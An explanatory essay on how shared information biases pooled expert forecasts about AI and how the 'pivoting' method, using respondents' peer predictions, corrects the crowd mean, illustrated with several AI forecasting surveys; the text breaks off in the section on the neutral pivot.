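# Correcting pooled expert forecasts about AI for information the experts share

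## How shared information distorts a pooled forecast

A pooled forecast combines several people's answers to one question into a single answer, usually by averaging them. Analysts use pooling when past data offer little guidance, as with the future of artificial intelligence. Several surveys have asked large numbers of researchers about that future. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same calculation for the 2022 survey gave 2060.

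Experts in one field tend to read the same reports and follow the same test results, so a misleading source can push many of their forecasts in the same direction, and averaging more forecasts doesn't remove the shared error. In pivoting, a method for correcting this error, each respondent gives a forecast and guesses the average of everyone else's forecasts. The method then moves the crowd's average forecast away from those guesses. Asa Palley worked out the method in a dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (2016), and developed it with Jack Soll in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019).

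### Why averaging works

The statistician Francis Galton showed in 1907 that the plain average of a crowd's estimates was more accurate than the individual estimates, according to the review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019). Soll, a professor at Duke University, shows his students the same effect by asking how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that the guesses run from $20 to $2,000 and average $70, while the right answer is $69. A student picked at random misses by $45 on average, a pair of students by $35 and a trio by $30.

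A pooled forecast can be accurate even if no individual forecaster is, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. Soll says this requires the guesses to "bracket" the truth, or fall on both sides of it, and that they do so only when people bring different information, training or methods to the problem.

Each forecast is the truth plus an error. Suppose the errors average zero over many questions and have variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter. If the errors are independent, the mean of n forecasts has error variance σ²/n. Averaging a hundred forecasts then cuts the typical error to a tenth of a single forecast's, averaging ten thousand cuts it to a hundredth, and adding still more can make it as small as we like.

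### When errors move together

Now let every pair of errors have the same correlation ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. The error variance of the mean becomes

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The variance of the sum of the n errors contains one σ² term for each forecaster and one ρσ² term for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of forecasters. Dividing this variance by n² gives the formula. As n grows, the contribution of the σ² terms shrinks toward zero, but the contribution of the ρσ² terms does not, because there are almost n² of them. The variance of the average therefore approaches ρσ².

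The same expression gives an exchange rate between correlated and independent forecasters. Set it equal to σ²/m, solve for m, and the answer is the effective number of independent forecasters:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

This result goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which called the resulting upper bounds "remarkably low". Even with a correlation that seems low, ρ = 0.2, 300 respondents are worth only 300 / (1 + 299 × 0.2) = 4.9 independent ones. The ceiling is 1/ρ, which here is five. Ten respondents are already worth 3.6, and increasing the survey from 300 respondents to 3,000 only raises their worth from 4.9 to 4.99.

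The value 0.2 is only an illustration, and researchers have found much higher correlations between experts in other fields. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects values of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These values should not be put straight into the formula, because they measure correlation between the experts' opinions and the formula needs correlation between their errors. Two excellent forecasters will agree closely because both are close to the truth, and that agreement does not distort the pooled forecast.

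Broomell and Budescu also describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five facts to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. Their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60, well short of 1, because people weigh the same facts differently and turn their judgments into numbers inconsistently. A wide spread of answers is therefore weak evidence that respondents know different things.

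### One report, counted a hundred times

The formula takes the correlation as given. A small example shows how sharing a source produces it, and why the damage is partly avoidable.

Suppose a hundred researchers each estimate the year in which some AI milestone will arrive. All of them have read the same report, which points to 2040. Each also has one clue that nobody else has seen, perhaps an unpublished result from their own laboratory. Each clue is as reliable as the report, and the clues' errors are independent. A sensible researcher weights the report and the clue equally, so someone whose clue points to 2030 answers 2035. If the hundred clues average 2030, the hundred forecasts average 2035.

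Suppose instead that one person could see all the evidence. She would have 101 equally good pieces, one pointing to 2040 and a hundred averaging 2030, so she would give the report about 1% of the weight and forecast 2030.1. The report gets 50% of the weight in the average of the researchers' forecasts, because each of the hundred researchers counted it. Each was right to give it half the weight when they had only one other clue, but averaging keeps it at half even though there are a hundred other clues. A thousand researchers with similar clues would still average 2035.

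The errors in this example have a correlation of 0.5, so the formula counts the hundred researchers as about two independent ones. If each clue has error variance v, the average of their forecasts has a variance of about v/4, while the forecast of the person who sees every clue has a variance of v/101. The effective number of forecasters measures how much of the researchers' information the average captures, which in this example is only a small part of what they collectively know.

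Reweighting the forecasts cannot remove the distortion from shared information. When all the errors have the same variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation, equal weights are already the best. An analyst needs further information, which the second survey question provides.

A few terms make the problem easier to state. *Shared information* is what every respondent knows, and s stands for the value it points to (2040 in the example). *Private information* is what one respondent knows and the others do not, and t̄ is the average of these private signals (2030). The *crowd mean*, f̄, is the simple average of the forecasts (2035). A respondent who has private information on top of the shared information is a *maven*. In the example everyone is a maven. In the model most writers on pivoting use, only a fraction p of the crowd are mavens, each of whom gives weight w to the private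 signal, and the rest simply answer s. Averaging over both groups gives

f̄ = (1 − x)s + x·t̄, with x = p·w.

The quantity x is the *private share*. In a very large crowd, t̄ approaches the truth, so the crowd mean keeps a fraction 1 − x of any error in the shared information. If every respondent is a maven and w = ½, the mean keeps half of that error. If only one respondent in five is a maven, x falls to 0.1 and the crowd mean in the example moves to 2039, barely different from the report's date. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, derives the same limit for a crowd of only mavens and explains that adding respondents does not help because each new prediction includes s again.

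A *peer prediction* is a respondent's estimate of the average forecast the others will give, and ḡ is the mean of these estimates. People know that their colleagues have read the report, but not what private clues those colleagues hold. Their best guess is that those clues resemble their own overall view. A researcher who has settled on 2035 will expect the others to have clues near 2035 and to average them with the report's 2040, giving 2037.5. Over the whole crowd, ḡ is also 2037.5. This is closer to the report's date than the crowd mean is, so comparing ḡ with the crowd mean shows whether the shared information lies above or below the crowd mean.

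### Three faults that "overconfident" runs together

People who worry about shared sources sometimes call a survey's mean overconfident. That can refer to three different faults, and correcting one may not help with another.

One fault is that the crowd mean lies too close to what the shared sources imply. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, calls this shared-information bias and notes that it "does not diminish as the size of the crowd increases". Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) had already shown the same bias in finance. In *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, they showed that averaging analysts' forecasts of company earnings gives too much weight to what all the analysts know and too little to what each knows separately. They proposed moving the current mean further in the direction it had last moved, whereas pivoting uses peer predictions to find the direction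 of the correction.

Shared information also makes the usual error bar around the mean too narrow. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the answers divided by √n, which is right only if the respondents' errors are independent. Suppose individual errors about a date have a standard deviation of ten years. With 300 independent respondents, the standard error of the mean is about seven months. If the correlation between respondents' errors is ρ = 0.2, it is four and a half years, nearly eight times as large.

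A narrow band around a pooled forecast can legitimately show how precisely we know the respondents' average view, but it doesn't show how certain the arrival date is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a narrower band for 2023 than for 2022 and attributes the change to a larger sample, which gave a more precise estimate of the average view. The respondents' predictions had not converged.

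The remaining fault applies only to probabilities and works in the opposite direction, because an average of probabilities is often underconfident. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. If every forecaster says 60% and each relies on different information, someone who had all of that information should be much more confident than 60%. Suppose ten people start from even odds, and each finds one independent piece of evidence that raises the probability to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Together the ten pieces justify odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%, but the average of the ten forecasts is still 60%.

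This underconfidence is not limited to the example. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that if each forecaster uses some body of information correctly, any weighted average that mixes differing forecasts lies too close to the base rate, the figure one would give knowing nothing about the particular case. Averaging whole probability distributions causes a similar problem. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that an average of well-calibrated distributions can be poorly calibrated, because disagreement between the forecasters spreads it out.

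Multiplying the odds would correct the excess caution if the evidence were separate. If all ten people had read the same article, the right answer would be 60%, but multiplying would count the article ten times and produce an unjustified 98%. Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002) found this problem in laboratory experiments at Hewlett-Packard, described in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*. Their rule for multiplying forecasts together worked well when participants had only private clues, but could do much worse when some clues were public. They responded by adding a second task, an early relative of the peer prediction, in which participants bet on what they thought everyone in the room knew.

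An average of probabilities can be underconfident (too close to 50%) and also have too narrow an error bar. Suppose 300 experts give an event an average probability of 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The textbook 95% margin of error is about two points either way. If the experts hold different pieces of evidence that mostly point the same way, their combined evidence could support a probability of 80%, far outside that margin.

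"The mean is overconfident" accurately describes an error bar that is too narrow, but an averaged probability that is too close to 50% is underconfident. The phrase doesn't describe shared-information bias either, because that bias can make the mean too high or too low, and too extreme or not extreme enough. Suppose a widely read report has persuaded everyone that an event is 90% likely, and private evidence pulls the mean forecast down to 80%. Removing the bias would move the forecast below 80%, whereas the standard correction for underconfidence, which makes averaged probabilities more extreme, would move it above 80%.

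Pivoting adjusts the pooled estimate for shared-information bias, but the analyst must work out the error bar separately. The exact size of the adjustment depends on the private share, which the analyst can calculate only by knowing how many respondents are mavens and how much weight their private information deserves. Analysts rarely know either, and Rilling warns that underestimating them can lead to large errors. Past accuracy might help identify the better-informed respondents, but a forecast for 2047 can't be scored until then. The simplest pivots need only the forecasts and the peer predictions, which leaves the question of whether they can correct shared-information bias in AI surveys when nobody knows what information each respondent has.

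## What respondents to AI surveys have read in common

How much shared information distorts forecasts about AI depends on what the forecasters have read, which nobody records. Indirect evidence comes from the background figures that some organisers show every respondent beside a question, and from the written reasons that some collect. Enough forecasts can also now be compared with their outcomes.

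### Who answers the surveys

The forecast of 2047 comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues in 2022, offered them $50 each and got 2,778 replies. The group asked respondents when AI would reach broad milestones and manage each of 39 narrower tasks. Each person saw only some of the questions, so the 2047 figure is based on 1,714 answers.

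The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts on a particular threat to humanity, and others were *superforecasters*, people chosen for their record of accuracy on short-range questions. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers review the first results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

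The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include much-cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. All participants get new questions each month, usually with background notes, links to sources and a current figure to start from. Both XPT and LEAP have included some questions that ask respondents to predict other people's answers.

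The AI Digest, an online publication, runs an annual survey on the coming year's AI progress. The 421 respondents to the 2025 survey came mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. People who follow the same newsletter and accounts probably read much of the same material.

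AI Digest and LEAP mostly publish medians, whereas the pivoting formulas use the crowd mean. A median is less sensitive to a few extreme answers, but it does not correct an error that most respondents share.

### Figures printed beside the question

Everyone who took the AI Digest survey saw an out-of-date revenue figure. Respondents were forecasting the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The questionnaire gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that sum dated from August 2024. By December 2024 the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

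We can redo the forecast to see how much the old figure mattered. A respondent who put the end-of-2024 total at $4.7 billion and forecast $16 billion for a year later expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion. By this estimate, the correct figure would have removed $5.8 billion, or 40%, of the $14.4 billion shortfall. Epoch AI instead used the growth rates in respondents' written reasons. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

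Even 40% may be too high. If the median respondent knew that $4.7 billion was an August figure, forecasting $16 billion sixteen months later implied growth of 2.5-fold a year, well within the range that respondents mentioned. At that rate, revenue would have reached about $6.4 billion in December 2024, so this person would have forecast $16 billion from either starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains between none and two-fifths of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in 2025, much more than the median respondent had expected.

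Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, the lowest share among the seven questions for which Epoch AI reports one. On the benchmark questions the share ran from 70% to 87%. (A benchmark is a standard set of test problems for AI models.) The medians on those questions were also much closer:

| Question | Figure at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
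|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

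Some of the starting figures for benchmarks were also flawed, but they did less harm. The 24% on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own test of its o3 model, while Epoch AI, whose measurements decided the outcome, got at best 18.7% for the same model. The median forecast was still within a point of the result. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey had been open for several weeks before the organisers replaced an old score of 55%. Some respondents reasoned from that low figure, which should have pulled the median down, but the median was seven points too high.

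Of the four benchmarks scored in percent, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, and the starting figure doesn't seem to have been the problem. Many respondents argued that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test because such scores would invite scrutiny. Many people can think of this plausible argument without reading it in a report, and it pushed respondents' forecasts in the same direction.

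In a more recent case, from LEAP, the starting figure went out of date while people were answering. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate drops below a chosen level. It calls this length the model's *time horizon*. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP panellists forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

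These three groups know very different amounts about AI, but their medians are nearly the same. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's published trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that the time horizon at 50% success doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Someone with no private information could have reached the expert median by extending the trend from the starting figure.

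On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That almost matched the experts' median forecast for December. If growth continued at the same pace from the new figure, the result would reach about 6.6 hours by the end of the year, nearly twice that forecast. The starting figure may therefore have mattered more here than in the revenue question.

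The year-end result may be hard to determine. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, later made her own forecast from the public series and erred in the same direction as the panel. In January 2026 she started from a time horizon of about five hours at 50% success, extended the trend, added an allowance for a possible speed-up and forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, though with a range from 5.3 to 66, and she called her forecast much too conservative.

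Extending a trend does not explain all of the panel's answers. If models' time horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight hours by the autumn of 2027. When Forecasting Research Institute staff asked when models would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Panellists evidently expected progress to slow, or used some other reasoning for longer-range forecasts.

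Forecasters who see the same starting figure can still give different answers. LEAP panellists who forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 all saw a current figure of 2%, but Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast of 18% for experts and 10% for the public. The 2% figure came from an early version of a study, and the midpoint of the later version's range is 4.1%.

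Experts and the public gave similar forecasts of AI's share of US electricity use in 2030, with the median expert answering 7%. For this question, the organisers had supplied forecasts as well as a current figure. These included a projection of 4.6% to 9.1% for all data centres and another of about 10% for AI alone. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many respondents anchored on projections from institutions. That makes electricity the more worrying case for pooling, because hundreds of answers may largely repeat a few published estimates.

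### One statement about a Millennium problem

Panellists can also find sources themselves, so some may use a source that others don't. This happened with a LEAP question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of them. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

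LEAP staff analysed the written reasons and found that people with high forecasts frequently cited a single statement from January 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. People with low forecasts mostly left the statement out or dismissed it as company talk. One of them quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from solving these problems. Many pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

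Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the LEAP study, called the DeepMind statement the biggest influence on his forecast. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median. In an interview for the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he said he had expected others to give the statement more weight and suggested that some had never seen it, saying that "we aren't all forecasting on the same information."

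His remark shows why information can be hard to sort into shared and private. The statement was public, but some respondents didn't know of it, so it was not shared in the strict sense. It also wasn't private in the way a researcher's unpublished result is. A hundred people who rely on one statement have only one piece of evidence among them. If it is misleading, they will all be wrong, and averaging their "private" signals would not cancel that error.

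The answers also varied widely. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave less than about 30% and another quarter gave more than about 81%. As in the *Time* magazine study, many interpreted the same facts differently. High forecasters took AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a sign of rapid progress, while low forecasters replied that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that, across the field, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

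AI solved two Millennium problems within fifteen months of the survey. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, produced by one of its internal systems, that fluid motion under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing but wrong about the company. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the next day independent mathematicians confirmed the 17 million lines of Lean code with several proof checkers.

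The forecasts of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030 look much too low as estimates of what AI could do, but the question's exact wording complicates the comparison. According to Murphy and colleagues, the resolution rule requires "credible reports" from the Clay Institute that a solution came from AI or from people who testify to substantial help from AI. For the Riemann proof, most of a panel of five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the proof would probably have been impossible without it.

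The rule doesn't mention the prize, but many respondents assumed that the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules applied. Those rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If they apply, neither proof can count before the autumn of 2028, and the question will resolve "no" for 2027. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 for this reason. The institute has posted a statement on each of the two announcements, in *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) and *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), so LEAP's organisers will have to decide what counts as a credible report.

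The median of 10% therefore mixes beliefs about mathematics with beliefs about Clay's procedures, and we can't tell how much each contributed. Respondents who had studied the rules most carefully might have given the lowest forecasts for 2027 even though they expected AI to succeed. The 2030 forecast is less affected, though Clay took more than seven years to award its only prize so far.

Forecasters were surprised again after Navier–Stokes had been solved. According to Williams, superforecasters in a later LEAP survey gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve a further Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Prediction markets also gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. These people used different material and methods, so a misleading common source is a less natural explanation for their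 surprise than an event that almost nobody expected.

### News that reaches everyone

A single piece of news can quickly shift the forecasts of a whole group. The AI Digest survey was open when o3's results raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% below the eventual outcome before the release and around 10% above it afterwards. The people who answered early may have differed from those who answered late, but this is the closest any result from these surveys comes to isolating the effect of one shared source.

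The AI Impacts surveys show a larger shift over a longer time. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming workers at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. If researchers had changed their minds for unrelated reasons, most of the changes would have cancelled out over so many answers. A shift of 13 years suggests that many of them had seen the same thing. An obvious candidate is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys, in November 2022, but the shift alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

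Changes in the survey might have contributed to the shift. AI Impacts recruited from twice as many conferences in 2023, so the two groups of respondents differed somewhat. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing the same question differently can move forecasts by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the shift, but AI Impacts kept almost all of its questions the same between the two rounds. The common shift also doesn't mean that respondents made a common error. Neither date has arrived, and researchers ought to revise their forecasts when something important happens.

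XPT's forecasts about AI were too low compared with actual outcomes. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%. Language models also did better than participants expected on three benchmarks, two of them broad tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

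The four misses in the same direction are closer to one piece of evidence for a shared mistake than to four, because better language models raised the results on all four. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was bound to be wrong about each. Participants also did not expect slow progress in every technology, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median expert forecast 0.60 million tonnes and the median superforecaster 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

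On the 38 XPT questions with known answers, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of simple rules partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. We would also expect this result if pooling had removed individual errors but left shared ones.

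Forecasters' errors can also be correlated for reasons other than shared information. Suppose each forecaster's error about a date is the sum of a personal mistake and the effect of a breakthrough that nobody could have foreseen. If each part has a standard deviation of ten years, the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, the same as in the example of the hundred researchers who had all read one report. In that example, someone who saw every researcher's clue could have removed nearly all of the error. Here, none of the clues concern the breakthrough, so even someone who saw them all would still typically miss by ten years.

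Forecasts and outcomes alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases from each other, or from one where respondents share the same bad reasoning, as many did on Cybench. A correction depends on whether some respondents knew something that the average didn't reflect. If a few people in the AI Digest survey had good reason to expect OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales to grow almost fivefold, the crowd's $16 billion forecast largely left out their evidence. Otherwise, no way of combining the answers could have reliably produced $30.4 billion.

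## How pivoting works

A forecast is a single number that combines shared and private evidence, so any weight an analyst gives it applies to both. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) describes this as a general difficulty in pooling forecasts. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, notes that dropping the less informed respondents doesn't solve this problem, because experts use the shared information too.

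An expert's peer prediction reflects the same shared and private information as their own forecast, but relatively more of the shared information. Because the proportions differ, an analyst who has both the forecast and the peer prediction can start to separate the two kinds of information.

### What each respondent knows

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* models evidence as equal units, like coin flips. Suppose people are estimating how often a bent coin lands heads. Before seeing any flips, they all lean towards 50%, about as firmly as if they had already seen five heads in ten flips. They then watch the same ten flips, and seven land heads. This is equivalent to seeing 12 heads in 20 flips, so their shared information gives an estimate of 60%.

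In symbols, the common starting belief μ₀ is worth m₀ observations, and the public signal s₁ is the average of m₁ observations. The shared information is their weighted average:

s = (m₀μ₀ + m₁s₁) / m, with m = m₀ + m₁.

Each maven also has a private signal t, the average of ℓ further observations. Suppose one maven watches another 20 flips alone and counts nine heads, so that t is 45%. She now has 21 heads in the equivalent of 40 flips and forecasts 52.5%. In general a maven's forecast is

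(1 − w)s + w·t, with w = ℓ / (m + ℓ).

The weight w is the fraction of her evidence that is private, here 20 out of 40, or one half.

The literature calls the remaining respondents, who forecast s, laypeople, whatever their professional standing. In a survey of AI researchers, a layperson could be a famous professor who knows nothing about the particular question beyond what everyone has read.

The same arithmetic works for forecasts of a date if, instead of counting flips, we treat each piece of evidence as a noisy estimate of the date and weight it by its precision.

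### The second answer

Each respondent now guesses the others' average forecast. Laypeople again answer s. They know that some of the others are mavens, but have no reason to expect the mavens' private evidence to point above s rather than below it.

The maven with the coin expects the laypeople to say 60%. Another maven has seen 20 flips that she hasn't. Since she now thinks the coin lands heads 52.5% of the time, her best guess is that 52.5% of those flips were heads. That maven would then average 52.5% with the shared 60% and forecast 56.25%. If half the crowd are mavens, she predicts that the crowd's average forecast will be about 58.1%.

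Replacing the numbers with symbols, and writing f for her own forecast, her peer prediction is

(1 − p)s + p[(1 − w)s + w·f].

Since f is itself (1 − w)s + w·t, this simplifies to

(1 − pw²)s + pw²·t.

In this formula, a maven's peer prediction lies a fraction x of the way from s to her own forecast, where x is the private share, p·w. In the coin example, x is one quarter, so her peer prediction is 58.1%, a quarter of the way from 60% to 52.5%. The maven expects the others to have moved away from the shared information in the same direction as she has, but less far, partly because some of them have no private information.

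### Four points on a line

The crowd mean, as before, is f̄ = (1 − x)s + x·t̄. Averaging the peer predictions of laypeople and mavens in the same way gives

ḡ = (1 − p)s + p[(1 − pw²)s + pw²·t̄] = (1 − x²)s + x²·t̄.

The private share appears squared because it reduces the effect of the private evidence twice. The mavens' forecasts move only part of the way from s towards the private evidence, and their peer predictions move only part of the way towards those forecasts.

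Suppose a large crowd estimates when an AI milestone will arrive. The shared information points to 2048, and the private clues average 2036, which is also the true date. With x = 0.5, the mean forecast is 2042, halfway from 2048 to 2036, and the mean peer prediction is 2045, a quarter of the way. The organiser sees only these two means.

Subtracting the two averages gives the gap:

f̄ − ḡ = (x − x²)(t̄ − s) = x(1 − x)(t̄ − s).

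The factor x(1 − x) is positive for any x between 0 and 1, so the gap has the same sign as t̄ − s and always points from the shared information towards the private. Here the gap is minus three years, so the private information favours an earlier date than the shared information does.

The gap between f̄ and ḡ shows which way to correct the mean, but not how far. It equals x(1 − x) times the distance between s and t̄, so it is largest at x = 0.5, where it is a quarter of that distance, and falls to zero at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 1 the forecasts rest entirely on private evidence and the mean needs no correction, while at x = 0 nobody has any private evidence for a correction to use. The gap is also zero when the shared and private evidence happen to agree, so an organiser who finds that f̄ and ḡ are equal can't tell which of these three situations applies.

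### The full correction

From the crowd mean to the private evidence is a distance of (1 − x)(t̄ − s). The gap is x times that distance. Dividing the gap by x therefore gives the whole of the missing step:

t̄ = f̄ + (1/x)(f̄ − ḡ).

With x = 0.5, the missing step is six years, twice the three-year gap, so the estimate moves from 2042 to 2036. The organiser can also move the other way from the crowd mean to recover the shared information, which equals f̄ − (f̄ − ḡ)/(1 − x), or 2048. Peker explains that the method is named after these two moves. The organiser pivots from the crowd mean towards ḡ to estimate the shared information, pivots away from ḡ to estimate the average private signal, and then combines the two in the right proportions.

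In a large crowd, the private signals should get almost all the weight. With K mavens, s should get only m/(m + Kℓ). How large the crowd must be depends on how much private evidence each maven has. If each maven in the coin example had seen only one private flip, a hundred of them would have 100 private flips to set against the 20 shared ones, and s should get a sixth of the weight. The formula above gives s no weight at all, so it is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large crowd.

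To apply the full correction, the organiser needs to know x, the private share. The survey provides two numbers, f̄ and ḡ, but the model has three unknowns, s, t̄ and x, so many combinations fit the same results. For example, suppose f̄ is 2042 and ḡ is 2045. These averages fit an x of 0.5, with the shared information pointing to 2048 and the private evidence to 2036. They also fit an x of 0.8, with the shared information at 2057 and the private evidence at about 2038, or an x of 0.25, with 2046 and 2030. If x were 0.1, the private evidence would point to 2012.

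Guessing x too low is riskier than guessing it too high. Suppose that x is 0.5. An organiser who guesses 0.8 corrects too little and gets 2038, which is still much better than the crowd mean. One who guesses 0.25 gets 2030, which is six years too early and so as far off as the crowd mean, which was six years too late. One who guesses 0.1 gets 2012. Any guess below half the true private share gives an estimate worse than the mean, with no limit to how much worse. In this model, guessing too high never makes the estimate worse than the mean, because the correction stops short of the truth.

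A third question could in principle determine x. If the survey also asked people to guess the average of the others' peer predictions, the same reasoning would put the mean answer at (1 − x³)s + x³·t̄, or 2046.5 in the example. The step from 2045 to 2046.5 is half as long as the step from 2042 to 2045, and this ratio equals x. Kong (2024), in *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, analyses chains of such questions and finds that in many settings the answers converge on the belief that all the forecasters started from, but concentrates on the single peer prediction as the most practical case. The ratio would also be very sensitive to error. If each of the three averages were off by only half a year, the estimate of x could land anywhere from about 0.1 to more than 1, even though x cannot exceed 1.

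### The minimal pivot

Even without an estimate of x, the organiser knows that it cannot exceed 1, because it is the product of two fractions. The full correction, 1/x times the gap, is therefore at least one times the gap. Moving the crowd mean by exactly that much gives the minimal pivot:

f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ) = 2f̄ − ḡ.

In the example, the minimal pivot gives 2039, which halves the crowd mean's error. For any private share x, the minimal pivot leaves a fraction (1 − x)² of the error in the shared information, whereas the crowd mean leaves 1 − x. In a large crowd, the minimal pivot can't overshoot. Palley worked out a separate pivot for each of three information models, and offered the minimal pivot as a simple alternative for an organiser who doesn't know which model applies.

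The minimal pivot's caution is also a weakness, because using one times the gap amounts to assuming that x = 1. That would mean everybody has private evidence and gives the shared information no weight. Such a crowd would need no correction, so hardly anyone would use a pivot on it. Rilling therefore argues for a larger correction. If the minimal pivot is a lower bound on the right correction, a slightly larger pivot must be more accurate whenever x is less than 1, which is nearly always.

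### The neutral pivot

How much larger can the pivot be before it becomes a gamble? Rilling's answer is to take the crowd mean as the default, since it is what most organisations use already, and to choose the largest pivot that can't do worse. That pivot is two times the gap:

f̄ + 2(f̄ − ḡ) = 3f̄ − 2ḡ.

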